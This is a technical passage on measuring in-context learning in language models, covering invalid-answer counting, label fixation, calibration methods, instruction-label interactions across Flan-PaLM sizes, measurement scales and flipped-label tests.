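Flan-PaLM-8B's 12 percent on SOT, where chance is 33.3, means that it got 6 of 50 items right. Uniform guessing would do that badly about one time in 1,900, so bad luck is a poor explanation even for a score picked out as the lowest in a large table. (With flipped labels, a score below chance can simply mean that the model kept to the ordinary meanings of the words.)

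The model may have kept naming a rare class, as GPT-3 did on CB. This is less likely here because the symbols changed from prompt to prompt, which would have spread any preference for certain symbols over all three classes. To name the same class each time, the model would have had to track which symbol stood for it. Alternatively, the model may have learned a wrong mapping. Its answers would then still carry information about the classes, just as a two-class score of 20 percent carries as much information as one of 80 percent.

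Invalid answers, such as class names copied from the instruction, are a simpler explanation. Let $v$ be the share of valid answers and $a_v$ the accuracy among them. Then the accuracy over all items is

$$a = v \times a_v.$$

If the model was only guessing whenever it gave a valid answer, $a_v$ is one third and $v$ must be 0.36. With 32 invalid answers and 6 correct guesses among the other 18, the model would get exactly this score. Without the instruction, it scored 34 percent, about what guessing among the symbols would give.

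In another experiment, Wei and colleagues found that the Flan-PaLM models did significantly worse than guessing when given one demonstration per class, no instruction and irrelevant labels. They suggest a similar explanation, that the models may not have recognised that the symbols were meant as labels. A tester can check this by counting invalid answers.

### Why invalid answers stay in the denominator

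Some testers drop the answers their program cannot read and compute accuracy on the rest. The invented results below, for 100 film reviews with the labels "foo" and "bar", show how this can affect the measured accuracy.

| Prompt | Right symbol | Wrong symbol | Invalid | Right, of all | Right, of valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With instruction | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45% | 75% |
| Without instruction | 60 | 38 | 2 | 60% | 61% |

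The instruction lowers the score by 15 points when all the reviews are counted, but raises it by about 14 when only valid answers are counted. The second comparison also uses different reviews in each row, and the 60 with valid answers in the first row may be the easier ones.

Now suppose that 36 of the 40 invalid answers were "positive" or "negative" and described the review correctly. With the instruction, the model then classified 81 of the 100 reviews correctly, but for 36 of them it used these words instead of the symbols. The instruction helped it recognise the task but made it less likely to use the symbols, which could not be seen from either percentage in the top row.

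The main score should therefore count invalid answers as wrong, and the number of invalid answers should appear beside it for every cell. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of how to choose among several language models, scores unreadable answers as incorrect and stores the raw output, the extracted answer and the extraction status for each model and item. With such records, a tester can later distinguish between words copied from the instruction, refusals, misspelled symbols and right answers that the program failed to find.

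How much invalid answers matter is clear from Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*. They ran four instruction-tuned models on nine classification datasets, with no demonstrations and with five. They sorted the outputs into valid answers, answers outside the set of classes (such as "neutral" in a two-class sentiment task), and answers that named an allowed class in wording the program did not recognise. Then they divided the gain from demonstrations according to how each item had changed. For answers outside the set, the part is

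$$\frac{n_{\text{outside} \to \text{right}} - n_{\text{right} \to \text{outside}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of items. They computed the same quantity for unrecognised wording. What remains is the number of valid answers that went from wrong to right, minus those that went from right to wrong, again divided by $N$.

The first two parts were positive for every model and task and made up much of the gain. The last was unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. Putting wrong labels in the demonstrations hardly changed how many answers became valid, which helps explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels reduced performance so little. An instruction that listed the labels worked about as well as the demonstrations.

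This division probably understates how much the model learned from the demonstrations. If an invalid answer becomes a right one, the whole gain counts as an effect on validity, although the demonstrations may also have helped the model choose the class. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also looked at the probabilities and found that predictions almost always depended on the labels in the demonstrations. Models could even learn truly novel tasks this way, though they struggled to overcome preferences from training. The results of Long and colleagues are therefore a good reason to count invalid answers, but not to conclude that models ignore the mapping.

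### A model can copy the labels without learning the mapping

*In-Context Fixation*, from May 2026, shows the opposite danger, in which nearly every answer looks valid but the model has learned nothing about the inputs. Liu tested six base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The main task was to label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as dog or cat after eight demonstrations. When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 0 to 12 percent, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. Liu also tested three of the models on sentiment, temperature and size tasks, and their accuracy fell below 15 percent on all of them.

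These scores cover only the class that the demonstrations left out. A model that always answers "cat" scores 0 percent on dogs and 100 percent on cats, so on a balanced test set it would score 50 percent and appear to be guessing. Liu chose the one-sided score to make the effect visible, and confirmed that the effect also appears when the two labels are swapped.

A single demonstration could make a large difference. Qwen3-8B still got 42 percent of the dogs right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. One correctly labelled dog in the last position raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, while the same example in the first position had no effect. This matters for ordinary tests too, because four demonstrations drawn at random from two equally common classes will all have the same label one time in eight. That is a good reason to fix the number of demonstrations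 per class.

Liu then replaced the animal names with nonsense words. When every demonstration was labeled "foo", the four models in this experiment gave "foo" more than 92 percent of the probability. When the labels were drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", those five words together received 42 to 67 percent, while "dog" received less than 0.2 percent. The models took up these labels even though Liu had shuffled them among the demonstrations, which left no mapping to learn.

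In a four-cell test, a low count of invalid answers is therefore not evidence of learning, because a model may answer every prompt with "foo" or "bar" without having learned which label goes with which class. Only accuracy above chance, on a test with balanced classes, can show that it connected the labels with the inputs. Liu's experiment does not show that these models would fail to learn a consistent mapping, because Liu never gave them one with the nonsense labels.

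Liu goes further and argues that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of possible answers, but another of the experiments counts against this. When the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" a probability of 0.345 on descriptions of dogs, and Qwen3-8B gave it 0.409. With balanced labels that included "dog", the probabilities were 0.563 and 0.820. So the list restricted the answers much less when its words suggested an obvious category. Liu also takes the nonsense result as evidence against the theory that models infer a hidden task from the demonstrations. But eight lines in a row that end in a nonsense word are good evidence that the ninth will too, and a model that inferred "label at random" would behave the same way.

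Measurements inside the models suggest that they could still classify. Liu decoded the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B and found that the correct animal scored higher than the wrong one in nearly every case, even with eight "cat" labels, before later layers reversed the order. In Pythia-1B, copying the outputs of three attention layers from a run with correctly labelled demonstrations raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the correctly labelled run.

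The study is small. Most tasks had 10 test items per class, repeated over 10 to 20 random seeds, and no model was larger than 8 billion parameters. The main results come from base models. Two instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points on plain text prompts, but with their chat formats the gap was 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The percentages therefore should not be used as estimates for current chat models.

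### Dividing out a preference for one label

Label bias is a tendency to favour a label whatever the input is, such as preferring "cat" after many "cat" labels. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of GPT-3's instability to a bias towards three kinds of label: those that are frequent in the prompt, those near the end of the prompt, and those that are common words in the training data. In one sentiment prompt, swapping the order of two demonstrations lowered the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 88.5 to 51.3 percent.

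Their correction, contextual calibration, measures the bias with an input that has no content. The tester leaves everything in the prompt before the new input unchanged and puts "N/A" where the review would go.

 In one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent and "Negative" 38.2 percent for this empty input. The tester then divides each label's probability by the one it got with "N/A" and picks the largest result:

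$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid q, C)}{P(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)},$$

where $q$ is the new input and $C$ is the rest of the prompt. A review with 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative" would count as positive before the correction. Afterwards the values are 0.94 and 1.10, so it counts as negative. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs and gained up to 30 points of accuracy.

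In a four-cell test, the bias has to be measured separately in each cell, because the instruction and the labels can both change it. Correcting for it can then hide a real effect of the instruction. If an instruction about hate speech makes a model answer "hate" to nearly everything, calibration removes that bias, so an instruction that does harm in ordinary use looks harmless. Calibration can also hide fixation. With Pythia-1B on the dog-and-cat task, Liu found that calibration raised accuracy from 0 to 60 percent. Liu attributes the remaining 40 points to fixation, but this model reached only 56 percent with balanced demonstrations in the main experiment, so fixation may explain little of that gap.

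The empty input may not be neutral either. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that when a model judges whether a sentence follows from a question, replacing both with "N/A" looks like a match and pushes the answer towards "entailment".

### Competition between wordings

Holtzman and colleagues addressed a different source of error, in which a correct answer loses probability to a more common wording of the same idea. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub". If the listed option is "whirlpool bath", it may then score below a wrong option. Their correction divides the probability of each answer after the full question by its probability after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "the answer is:". The score then reflects how much the question raises the probability of an answer, so rare wordings are not penalized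 for being rare. On SST-2 without demonstrations, this raised the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 53.7 to 72.3 percent, but on BoolQ it lowered the same model's accuracy from 58.5 to 53.5 percent.

With an instruction and irrelevant labels, "bar" competes with "positive". The correction compares only "foo" and "bar", so it can mark a model correct when it would have written "positive". The correction can also add noise. For example, if the short phrase comes without the demonstrations, both symbols have probabilities close to zero, and "bar", the more common word, might be ten times as probable as "foo". Dividing by these probabilities would favour "foo" tenfold for reasons unrelated to the review. Liu observed that such near-zero denominators made the fixation on nonsense labels look stronger.

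Symbols of several tokens cause a related problem, which *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats as a separate bias. The probability of a label is the product of its token probabilities, so testers often average the logarithms per token to avoid penalising long labels. This can overcorrect when the symbols are copied from the prompt. Suppose "foo" is one token with probability 0.4, and another symbol has four tokens, the first with probability 0.4 and the others with 0.99 each, because the model is then completing a string it has seen. The products are almost equal, at 0.40 and 0.39, but averaging the logarithms gives per-token probabilities of 0.40 and 0.79, which strongly favours the long symbol. Using symbols with equal numbers of tokens makes this less likely.

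### Bias from the subject matter

The words in the inputs can bias a model towards a label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J random words from a dataset of tweets and asked it to label them "neutral" or "hate". The model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. Random English words produced no such preference, so an input like "N/A" would not reveal the bias.

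Their domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with words from the task. The tester randomly draws words from the unlabelled test inputs, as many as an average input contains, and records the model's label probabilities for the resulting text. The tester does this 20 times, averages the probabilities, and divides the label probabilities for each test input by these averages, as in contextual calibration. Across 24 datasets, this improved GPT-J's macro-F1 by 20 percent on average.

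Fei and colleagues also varied the instruction on three tweet datasets, using eight demonstrations. The scores are average macro-F1, and text-davinci-002 is an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

| Model and prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no instruction | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, instruction | 47.7 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| text-davinci-002, no instruction | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |
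| text-davinci-002, instruction | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

Adding the instruction raises GPT-3's score by 0.3 points without a correction and by 6.8 points with domain-context calibration. For text-davinci-002, the instruction raises the score by 5.6 points without the correction but lowers it by 3.8 points with it. Calibration can also reverse the effect of the labels. On the hate-speech tweets, GPT-J did better with "X" and "Y" than with "neutral" and "hate" before domain-context calibration, and worse after it.

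Which of these results to use depends on what the tester wants to know. Hostile vocabulary makes a model more likely to answer "hate", and this is part of the effect of using relevant labels. Domain-context calibration removes that effect from the cells with relevant labels but barely changes those with "X" and "Y". This is appropriate for testing whether the model can tell hateful tweets from others, but misleading for testing how the label words affect the answers that users get. The method also needs a collection of test inputs, which a model answering one prompt would not have, and it assumes that no label should be favoured in advance, which is wrong for a dataset where nine tweets in ten are harmless.

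The tester should therefore report uncorrected accuracy first, with a corrected score beside it for all four cells. If the instruction helps under one score and hurts under the other, the tester should report both results and check how often the model chose each label in each cell.

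## Reading the four accuracies

Wei and colleagues published uncorrected accuracies for all four cells, so these can also serve as a worked example of the arithmetic. The table gives the average accuracies over the eleven tasks, before any training on arbitrary labels. Guessing would score 42.4%. "Instruction only" means an instruction with irrelevant labels.

| Model | Both cues | Relevant labels only | Instruction only | Neither |
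|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 | 61.6 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| Flan-cont-PaLM-62B | 77.3 | 70.3 | 56.3 | 51.0 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 58.1 |

### Main effects and the interaction

Write $a_{\text{both}}$, $a_{\text{lab}}$, $a_{\text{ins}}$ and $a_{\text{none}}$ for the four columns. For Flan-PaLM-540B, adding the instruction to prompts with relevant labels raised accuracy by 82.2 − 77.4 = 4.8 points. Adding it to prompts with irrelevant labels raised accuracy by 70.7 − 58.1 = 12.6 points. The interaction is the difference between these two gains:

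$$(a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{lab}}) - (a_{\text{ins}} - a_{\text{none}}) = 4.8 - 12.6 = -7.8.$$

The interaction is the same when calculated from the effect of the labels. Relevant labels added 11.5 points when the prompt had an instruction and 19.3 when it did not, a difference of −7.8. A negative interaction means that each cue adds less when the other is present.

The main effect of a cue is its average gain over the two settings of the other cue. For the 540B model, the instruction gains 12.6 points if it is added before the labels but only 4.8 if it is added after them, so its main effect is 8.7 points. The main effect of the labels is 15.4 points. The two main effects add up to 24.1 points, the whole difference between "neither" and "both".

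| Model | Instruction's gain, relevant labels | Instruction's gain, irrelevant labels | Main effect of instruction | Main effect of labels | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | +2.3 | −1.8 | +0.3 | +19.5 | +4.1 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | +4.3 | +6.5 | +5.4 | +18.4 | −2.2 |
| Flan-cont-PaLM-62B | +7.0 | +5.3 | +6.2 | +20.2 | +1.7 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | +4.8 | +12.6 | +8.7 | +15.4 | −7.8 |

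The 8B model scores lower than the 540B model, and the instruction also affects it differently. Its interaction is positive because the instruction helped a little with relevant labels and hurt a little with irrelevant ones. These two effects nearly cancel, so the main effect of the instruction is close to zero.

Weber and colleagues warn that a factor's average effect can hide how much it matters in particular settings. In their experiments, calibration lowered accuracy on average for all but the smallest model. But it had eight significant interactions with other factors, and the 7-billion-parameter models reached their highest accuracies with calibration on, given particular instructions and examples.

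The negative effect on the 8B model also depends on a single task, SOT, where adding the instruction lowered this model's accuracy by 22 points. Without SOT, the average effect of the instruction with irrelevant labels changes from −1.8 to +0.2 points. It is therefore safer to say that the instruction had no overall effect on this model when the labels were symbols than to say that it did harm.

In all four models the main effect of the labels is larger than that of the instruction, but this does not mean that the models relied more on label words than on instructions. Replacing "positive" with "bar" removes a hint about the task and also gives the model something new to learn. Deleting an instruction only removes information. The label effect therefore includes the cost of learning the symbols, and the two main effects don't measure the same kind of thing. (The effect of the instruction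 also includes the change of template described earlier.)

### The interaction as a count of items

The interaction has a simple meaning if adding a cue never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Some items then need both cues, and for others either cue is enough. The remaining items need the instruction in particular, need the labels in particular, come out right in every cell, or come out wrong in every cell. Adding up the accuracies leaves only two of these groups:

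$$\text{interaction} = (\text{share that needs both cues}) - (\text{share for which either is enough}).$$

On this reading, −7.8 means that the share of test items for which either cue alone was enough was 7.8 percentage points larger than the share that needed both. It does not give the size of either share. They could be 7.8 and 0 percent, or 17.8 and 10 percent.

The assumption fails for the 8B model, since adding the instruction lowered its average with irrelevant labels. A tester who uses the same items in all four cells doesn't need the assumption, because the item-by-item records show which answers changed. Some of the recorded answers are lucky guesses, and running each item with several sets of demonstrations reduces their effect on the counts.

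### Ceilings and scales

Accuracy above chance is often easier to interpret than raw accuracy. With $c$ for the chance level, the corrected score is

$$\tilde a = \frac{a - c}{100 - c},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The 540B model's four averages become 0.69, 0.61, 0.49 and 0.27. The instruction now adds 0.08 with relevant labels and 0.22 with irrelevant ones, and the interaction is −0.14. Correcting each task by its own chance level before averaging also gives −0.14. The correction puts the score with neither cue in better perspective: 58.1 looks like 70 percent of 82.2, but the model had covered only 40 percent of the same distance from chance. It cannot remove the interaction or change its sign, because it only subtracts one constant and divides by another.

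The 100 percent limit on accuracy can create an interaction between the instruction and the labels. On the court-rulings task, the 540B model scored 98 percent with both cues, 94 with relevant labels only, 98 with the instruction only and 66 with neither. The instruction added 32 points when the labels were irrelevant, but could have added at most 6 when they were relevant, so the interaction had to be −26 or lower whatever the model scored with both cues. On SOT and Twitter complaints, accuracy with relevant labels was also too high for the instruction to add as much as it did with irrelevant labels. On the other eight tasks the average interaction is −4.0, about half the published figure. This may somewhat understate the interaction, because leaving out tasks where the instruction helped a lot with irrelevant labels also leaves out some real negative interactions.

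Psychologists have met the same problem. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveys experiments on why people miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. Some had found that a harder first target makes this effect larger, and others had not. The scores converged near 100 percent in every experiment that found a larger effect and in none of the others.

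Interactions can also appear when no score is at the limit. Suppose each cue adds a fixed amount to the evidence $x$, and accuracy on a two-class task is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The demonstrations alone give $x = 0$, the instruction adds 1.5 and relevant labels add 2. The accuracies are 50.0 percent with neither cue, 81.8 with the instruction, 88.1 with the labels and 97.1 with both. The instruction adds 31.8 points without the labels and 9.0 with them, although it adds the same amount of evidence each time. *Discourse on measurement* gives a parallel example from memory research, in which two influences add up in memory strength but interact in the probability of recall.

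A tester can undo this particular curve by converting each accuracy $a$ to its logit, $\ln\big(a/(100-a)\big)$. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that such transformations remove some interactions altogether. The interaction in the 540B averages shrinks but remains, since the instruction adds 0.30 on the logit scale with relevant labels and 0.55 with irrelevant ones.

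The interaction disappears on another reasonable scale, which counts only avoidable errors. Suppose that mislabelled and ambiguous items cap the attainable average at 89.3 percent. The instruction then reduces avoidable errors from 11.9 to 7.1 points with relevant labels, and from 31.2 to 18.6 with irrelevant labels. Both are reductions of 40 percent, so the two cues work independently on this scale. Only a cap of 89.3 percent removes the interaction exactly, and nobody has measured the real cap, but 89.3 is not an absurd value for hand-labelled tweets and legal clauses.

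*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that some order-preserving transformation can remove any interaction whose lines do not cross on a graph, but none can remove one whose lines do. With two cues, the tester has to draw the graph both ways, with each cue in turn on the horizontal axis, or check whether either cue changes from helping to hurting. The instruction always helped the 540B model, so that model's interaction depends on the scale used for accuracy. For the 8B model, the instruction's effect changed from +2.3 to −1.8, so no rescaling can remove the interaction, even though it is the smaller of the two. It does not, however, survive leaving out SOT.

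Raw accuracy is the right scale for estimating how many mistakes users will see. A claim that two cues share a mechanism, or replace each other inside the model, requires an interaction that holds on several scales and on tasks where accuracy can still improve.

### An interaction between the instruction and the style of label

Results from *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) show how much scoring can contribute. The paper tested instruction-tuned models, without demonstrations, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It labelled the same options with digits, letters or Roman numerals. Removing the instruction lowered the average accuracy of 17 models by 1.9 points with digits, 5.7 with letters and 10.8 with Roman numerals.

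The options were printed next to their labels, so the models did not have to learn what each label stood for. But Lim and Lim counted an answer as right only if it was the correct symbol alone, which their instruction asked for. Much of the difference may therefore come from models that chose the right option but wrote it in another form. Even with the instruction, ten of the 20 models scored below chance with Roman numerals. Two of them scored 0.00, so removing the instruction could not have lowered their scores.

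These results also show why a tester should judge an interaction by testing the difference between the two gains, not by comparing which separate effects are statistically significant. The loss of 1.9 points with digits was significant, but the larger loss of 5.7 points with letters was not, because the results with letters varied widely between models. One model lost 36 points and another gained nearly 15. Someone who compared only the significance labels would conclude that the instruction matters for digits and not for letters. Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction effect*, reviewed 645 neuroscience papers and found 221 that reported a significant interaction. In 93.2 percent of those, the researchers interpreted the interaction by comparing pairs of conditions, which can mislead in this way.

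### What idealised models would score

Simple hypothetical models make it easier to see which patterns the test can tell apart. Suppose the test has two balanced classes, and a model scores 90 percent when it knows the task and the right answer words, and 50 percent when it guesses. "Binding" a symbol means learning from the demonstrations which class it stands for.

| Idealised model | Both cues | Relevant labels only | Instruction only | Neither | Interaction |
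|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the label words | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Reads the instruction and binds symbols | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Learns only from the demonstrations | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Uses either cue and binds symbols | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| Uses either cue but cannot bind symbols | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Uses either cue but always answers a known task in ordinary words | 90 | 90 | 0 | 50 | +50 |

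Four different models have an interaction of zero, so the interaction is not useful without the four accuracies. Even the accuracies cannot distinguish the model that reads only label words from the model that also understands instructions but cannot bind symbols, because both get the same four scores.

Flan-PaLM-8B's averages are well above chance with relevant labels and close to chance without them. It may have ignored the instruction, or it may have understood it but failed to learn the symbols. Its score with an instruction and irrelevant labels rose to 58.2 after training on arbitrary labels, which favours the second explanation. The 540B model doesn't match any row of the table. Its averages may combine tasks on which it behaved like different rows, so it is worth checking the scores for single tasks before attributing one strategy to a model.

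### Both cues

Every model in the table scores 90 on the full prompt, so a high score here rules out none of them. A low score is more useful because it means either that the model cannot do the task even with all the help available, or that something is wrong with the prompt or the test labels.

With both cues, Flan-PaLM-8B scored 23.1 percent on tweets about atheism, below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Its scores with irrelevant labels were slightly higher, at 28.8 and 30.8 percent. There is little point in comparing these scores to find out which cue the model used, because there is no evidence that it could do the task. A pilot run on the full prompt can identify such tasks before the main test.

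### An instruction with irrelevant labels

Accuracy in this cell does not measure instruction use alone. A model may use the instruction to judge the reviewer's opinion and still lack the information to choose between "foo" and "bar". Two classes can be matched to the symbols in two ways, and three classes in six. If the model picks one of these matchings at random for each prompt, its average accuracy will be at chance, the same as that of a model that doesn't use the instruction.

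A high score shows that the model bound the symbols, because only the demonstrations contain that information. Comparing it with the score with neither cue helps show whether the model also used the instruction. On the court rulings, the 540B model rose from 66 to 98 percent when the prompt included the instruction, so the instruction or the template that came with it made a large difference. When sorting sentences into subjective and objective, the model scored 84 percent with the instruction and 77 without, so the demonstrations were enough for most of its success.

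A low score has at least three possible causes: the model did not use the instruction, could not link the symbols to their meanings, or answered in words instead of symbols. Counting invalid answers reveals the third. To separate the first two, the tester can add a line such as "bar means that the reviewer liked the film, and foo means the opposite". If accuracy then jumps, the model had failed to learn the symbols from the demonstrations. Because this line gives the labels a meaning, it belongs in a follow-up prompt, not in the four cells.

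### Relevant labels without an instruction

The label words may not fully specify the task. In the stance tasks, for example, "favor" and "against" don't identify the target of the stance. In the atheism dataset, the correct label for a prayer to a "Faithful God" is "against", but "favor" would be a sensible answer if the model assumed the target was religion. The demonstrations can show which target is meant, if the model uses them.

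This suggests that the instruction should help more on the four stance tasks, where it names the target, than on the other seven. The table shows the average gain from the instruction, in percentage points, when the labels were relevant, calculated from Wei and colleagues' accuracies for each task.

| Model | Four stance tasks | Seven other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | +1.5 | +2.7 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | +9.4 | +1.3 |
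| Flan-cont-PaLM-62B | +15.1 | +2.4 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | +6.4 | +3.9 |

The three larger models fit the prediction. The 8B model does not, but it was near or below chance on most of the stance tasks whatever the prompt contained. The instruction's effect also varied by task. It raised the 540B model's accuracy by 13.5 points on atheism and 11.9 on feminism, but only 1.5 on abortion, and lowered it by 1.5 on Hillary Clinton. Perhaps tweets about abortion and Clinton make their target obvious without the instruction.

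A low score in this cell can therefore mean that the words did not define the task, even if the model read them well. A high score is also ambiguous, because the model could have relied on the word prior or on the input-label pairs. A high score with neither cue shows that the pairs alone are enough for this model, though it may still rely on the words when they are present.

### Neither cue

A score above chance with neither cue is the clearest result, provided that the symbols carry no hint, because the model must have learned something from the pairs. A score at chance is hard to interpret. The model may have failed to identify the task or to learn which symbol goes with which class.

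In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 with demonstrations that fit two tasks equally well. In one prompt, every example labelled 1 is a positive film review and every example labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on sentiment or subject. They then tested the models on items where the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to nearly every alternative, including length and punctuation.

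The preferences were different for pairs of sentences. When the rule could be either "one sentence follows from the other" or "the text comes from a government document rather than from fiction", the original GPT-3 followed the type of text on 87.9 percent of the items. A tester who intended the inference rule would have scored it at 12.1 percent. On an ordinary test set, where the two features are unrelated, a model that followed the type of text would score about 50 percent and seem to have learned nothing, even though it had learned a rule that fits every demonstration.

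Several rules can fit the same prompt even when nobody designed it to be ambiguous. Suppose a feature unrelated to the task, such as containing a comma, is present in half of all inputs. The chance that it perfectly separates the two classes in $n$ demonstrations is $2^{1-n}$, which is one in 8 for four demonstrations and one in 128 for eight, the number that Wei and colleagues used in two-class tasks. Among a hundred independent features of this kind, at least one will fit eight demonstrations by chance more than half the time, but practically never 32.

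A tester can tell the two kinds of failure apart only if the demonstrations fit just one rule. Liu and colleagues could guarantee this for their artificial rules by listing every rule the set-up allowed and checking that only one matched the labels. Their models still predicted only 67 to 83 percent of new labels correctly, on average, and ambiguity in the demonstrations cannot explain the remaining errors.

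A tester can't list every rule that might fit a set of film reviews, but can write down the likely rivals, such as length, punctuation and subject, and choose demonstrations that contradict each one. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* compares ambiguous and identifying demonstrations on two recall tasks, one of which asks for the sport that goes with a country. Each comparison used the same template, test questions and number of examples. Identifying demonstrations gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally grew with more examples. If better demonstrations raise a low score, the original prompt had not identified the task; otherwise, the model more likely has trouble learning the mapping.

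### Why a small drop does not mean that a cue was unused

The court-rulings task is a real example of the problem that the imaginary models A and B illustrated. The 540B model scored 98 percent with both cues. It lost 4 points without the instruction and none without the relevant labels, but 32 points without either. If the tester had removed only one cue at a time, both would have looked nearly useless.

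*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses this logic for the internal parts of neural networks. If two causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing either one leaves the effect in place, so a test that removes one cause at a time misses both. In a related case, one cause produces the effect, and a second produces it only when the first is removed. The paper concludes that only testing all combinations guarantees finding the full mechanism. Two cues in a prompt give only four combinations, so testing them all takes little compute.

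The four accuracies cannot distinguish a model that uses the instruction and the label words together from one that uses the instruction whenever there is one and the labels only when it is missing. Experiments on models' internals suggest that one cue can substitute for the other. Davidson and colleagues extracted an internal signal from prompts with instructions and added it to prompts that had neither an instruction nor demonstrations. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20 percent to above 50. The signal from the instruction was thus enough on its own to make these models perform the task, even though demonstrations of the same task work mostly through other attention heads.

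Adding one cue at a time to a bare prompt has the opposite weakness, because it can show what each cue does alone but not what it adds to the other. Si and colleagues tested their remedies this way. When they tried to steer the original GPT-3 towards the less usual of two rules, relevant label words raised its use of that rule by 15.6 points and an instruction lowered it by 2.4. In the instruction-tuned version, label words raised it by 24.4 points and an instruction by 24.2, so the value of an instruction depends on the model. But they ran no prompts with both cues, so these results don't show whether the two gains would add up or overlap.

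If everything else in the prompt stays the same, a large drop in accuracy shows that the model's answers depended on the cue in that setting. A small drop is weaker evidence of this.

### Controls for the demonstrations

All four cells contain correctly labelled demonstrations, so we cannot tell from their accuracies how much the demonstrations helped when the labels were relevant. They may account for much of the 540B model's 82.2 percent accuracy or none of it. Wei and colleagues include no control for this in their four-cell results.

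One control is to remove the examples. The label words appear only next to the examples, so the prompt then needs a line that lists the allowed answers, and every prompt in the comparison should include the same line. With irrelevant labels, a model without examples should score at chance, since nothing in the prompt links the symbols to the classes. A higher score would show that the symbols carry some meaning for the task.

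Demonstrations can lower accuracy, but the four cells can't show this because they all include demonstrations. In Liu's dog-and-cat experiments, the models scored 90 to 100 percent without demonstrations. With eight correctly labelled, balanced demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B scored only 51 and 56 percent on descriptions of dogs. A tester who ran only prompts with demonstrations might have concluded that these two small models could not tell dogs from cats.

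The other control keeps the demonstrations but shuffles their labels, so only the pairing of inputs with labels changes. All the idealised models scored 90 on the full prompt. When the demonstration labels are shuffled, the models that rely on the instruction or the label words still score 90, but the one that learns only from demonstrations falls to 50.

Real models may behave less neatly, as the experiments with random labels showed. Examples that contradict the instruction might lower the score of a model that normally relies on the instruction, even if it had not been learning from the pairs. The tester should therefore run both controls and check how often the model gives each answer. If the model scores about as well with shuffled demonstrations as with correct ones, and better with either than with none, the examples helped mainly by showing the inputs, the format and the allowed answers.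 If it scores far lower with shuffled demonstrations than with none, the wrong labels caused part of the drop, and the gain from correct demonstrations over no demonstrations better measures what the examples contribute.

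## Flipping the labels so that the examples contradict the words

A model that scores well with "foo" and "bar" can learn a label mapping when the label words are no help. It may still fall back on the words when they disagree with the mapping, and flipped labels test this. Irrelevant labels remove the word prior, whereas flipped labels oppose it. The tester keeps "positive" and "negative" but exchanges them throughout the demonstrations:

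```
Warm, funny and over too soon.      ->  negative
The plot never wakes up.            ->  positive
We laughed all the way home.        ->  negative
Two dull hours in a cold cinema.    ->  positive
I would see it again tomorrow.      ->
```

A model that follows the demonstrations answers "negative" here, and a model that keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words answers "positive". Neither answer is a mistake, because nothing in the prompt settles which to follow, and a careful human might suspect that the labels were swapped by accident. The test measures what a model does when the examples contradict the words, not how capable it is. The prompt has no instruction because an ordinary one would support the usual meaning of the words.

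### Choosing which labels to exchange

With two classes, the labels can be swapped in only one way. The tester draws and orders the demonstrations as in the four cells, then flips every label. Both labels have to appear in the demonstrations. If they are all good reviews labelled "negative", a model that just repeats "negative" will seem to follow the flipped mapping on every good review in the test. The base models that Liu tested did repeat the label when all the demonstrations shared one, so equal numbers per class matter even more here than in the four cells.

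With more than two classes, the tester has to choose a permutation $\phi$ that reassigns the labels among the classes. No class should keep its own label, because its items would then not test the effect of flipping. Three classes allow two such permutations, four allow nine, and eight allow 14,833. Wei and colleagues dropped their tasks with more than two labels because they thought it was unclear how best to flip the labels. Krishna Kumar used a cycle for natural language inference, so that "entailment" became "neutral", "neutral" became "contradiction" and "contradiction" became "entailment".

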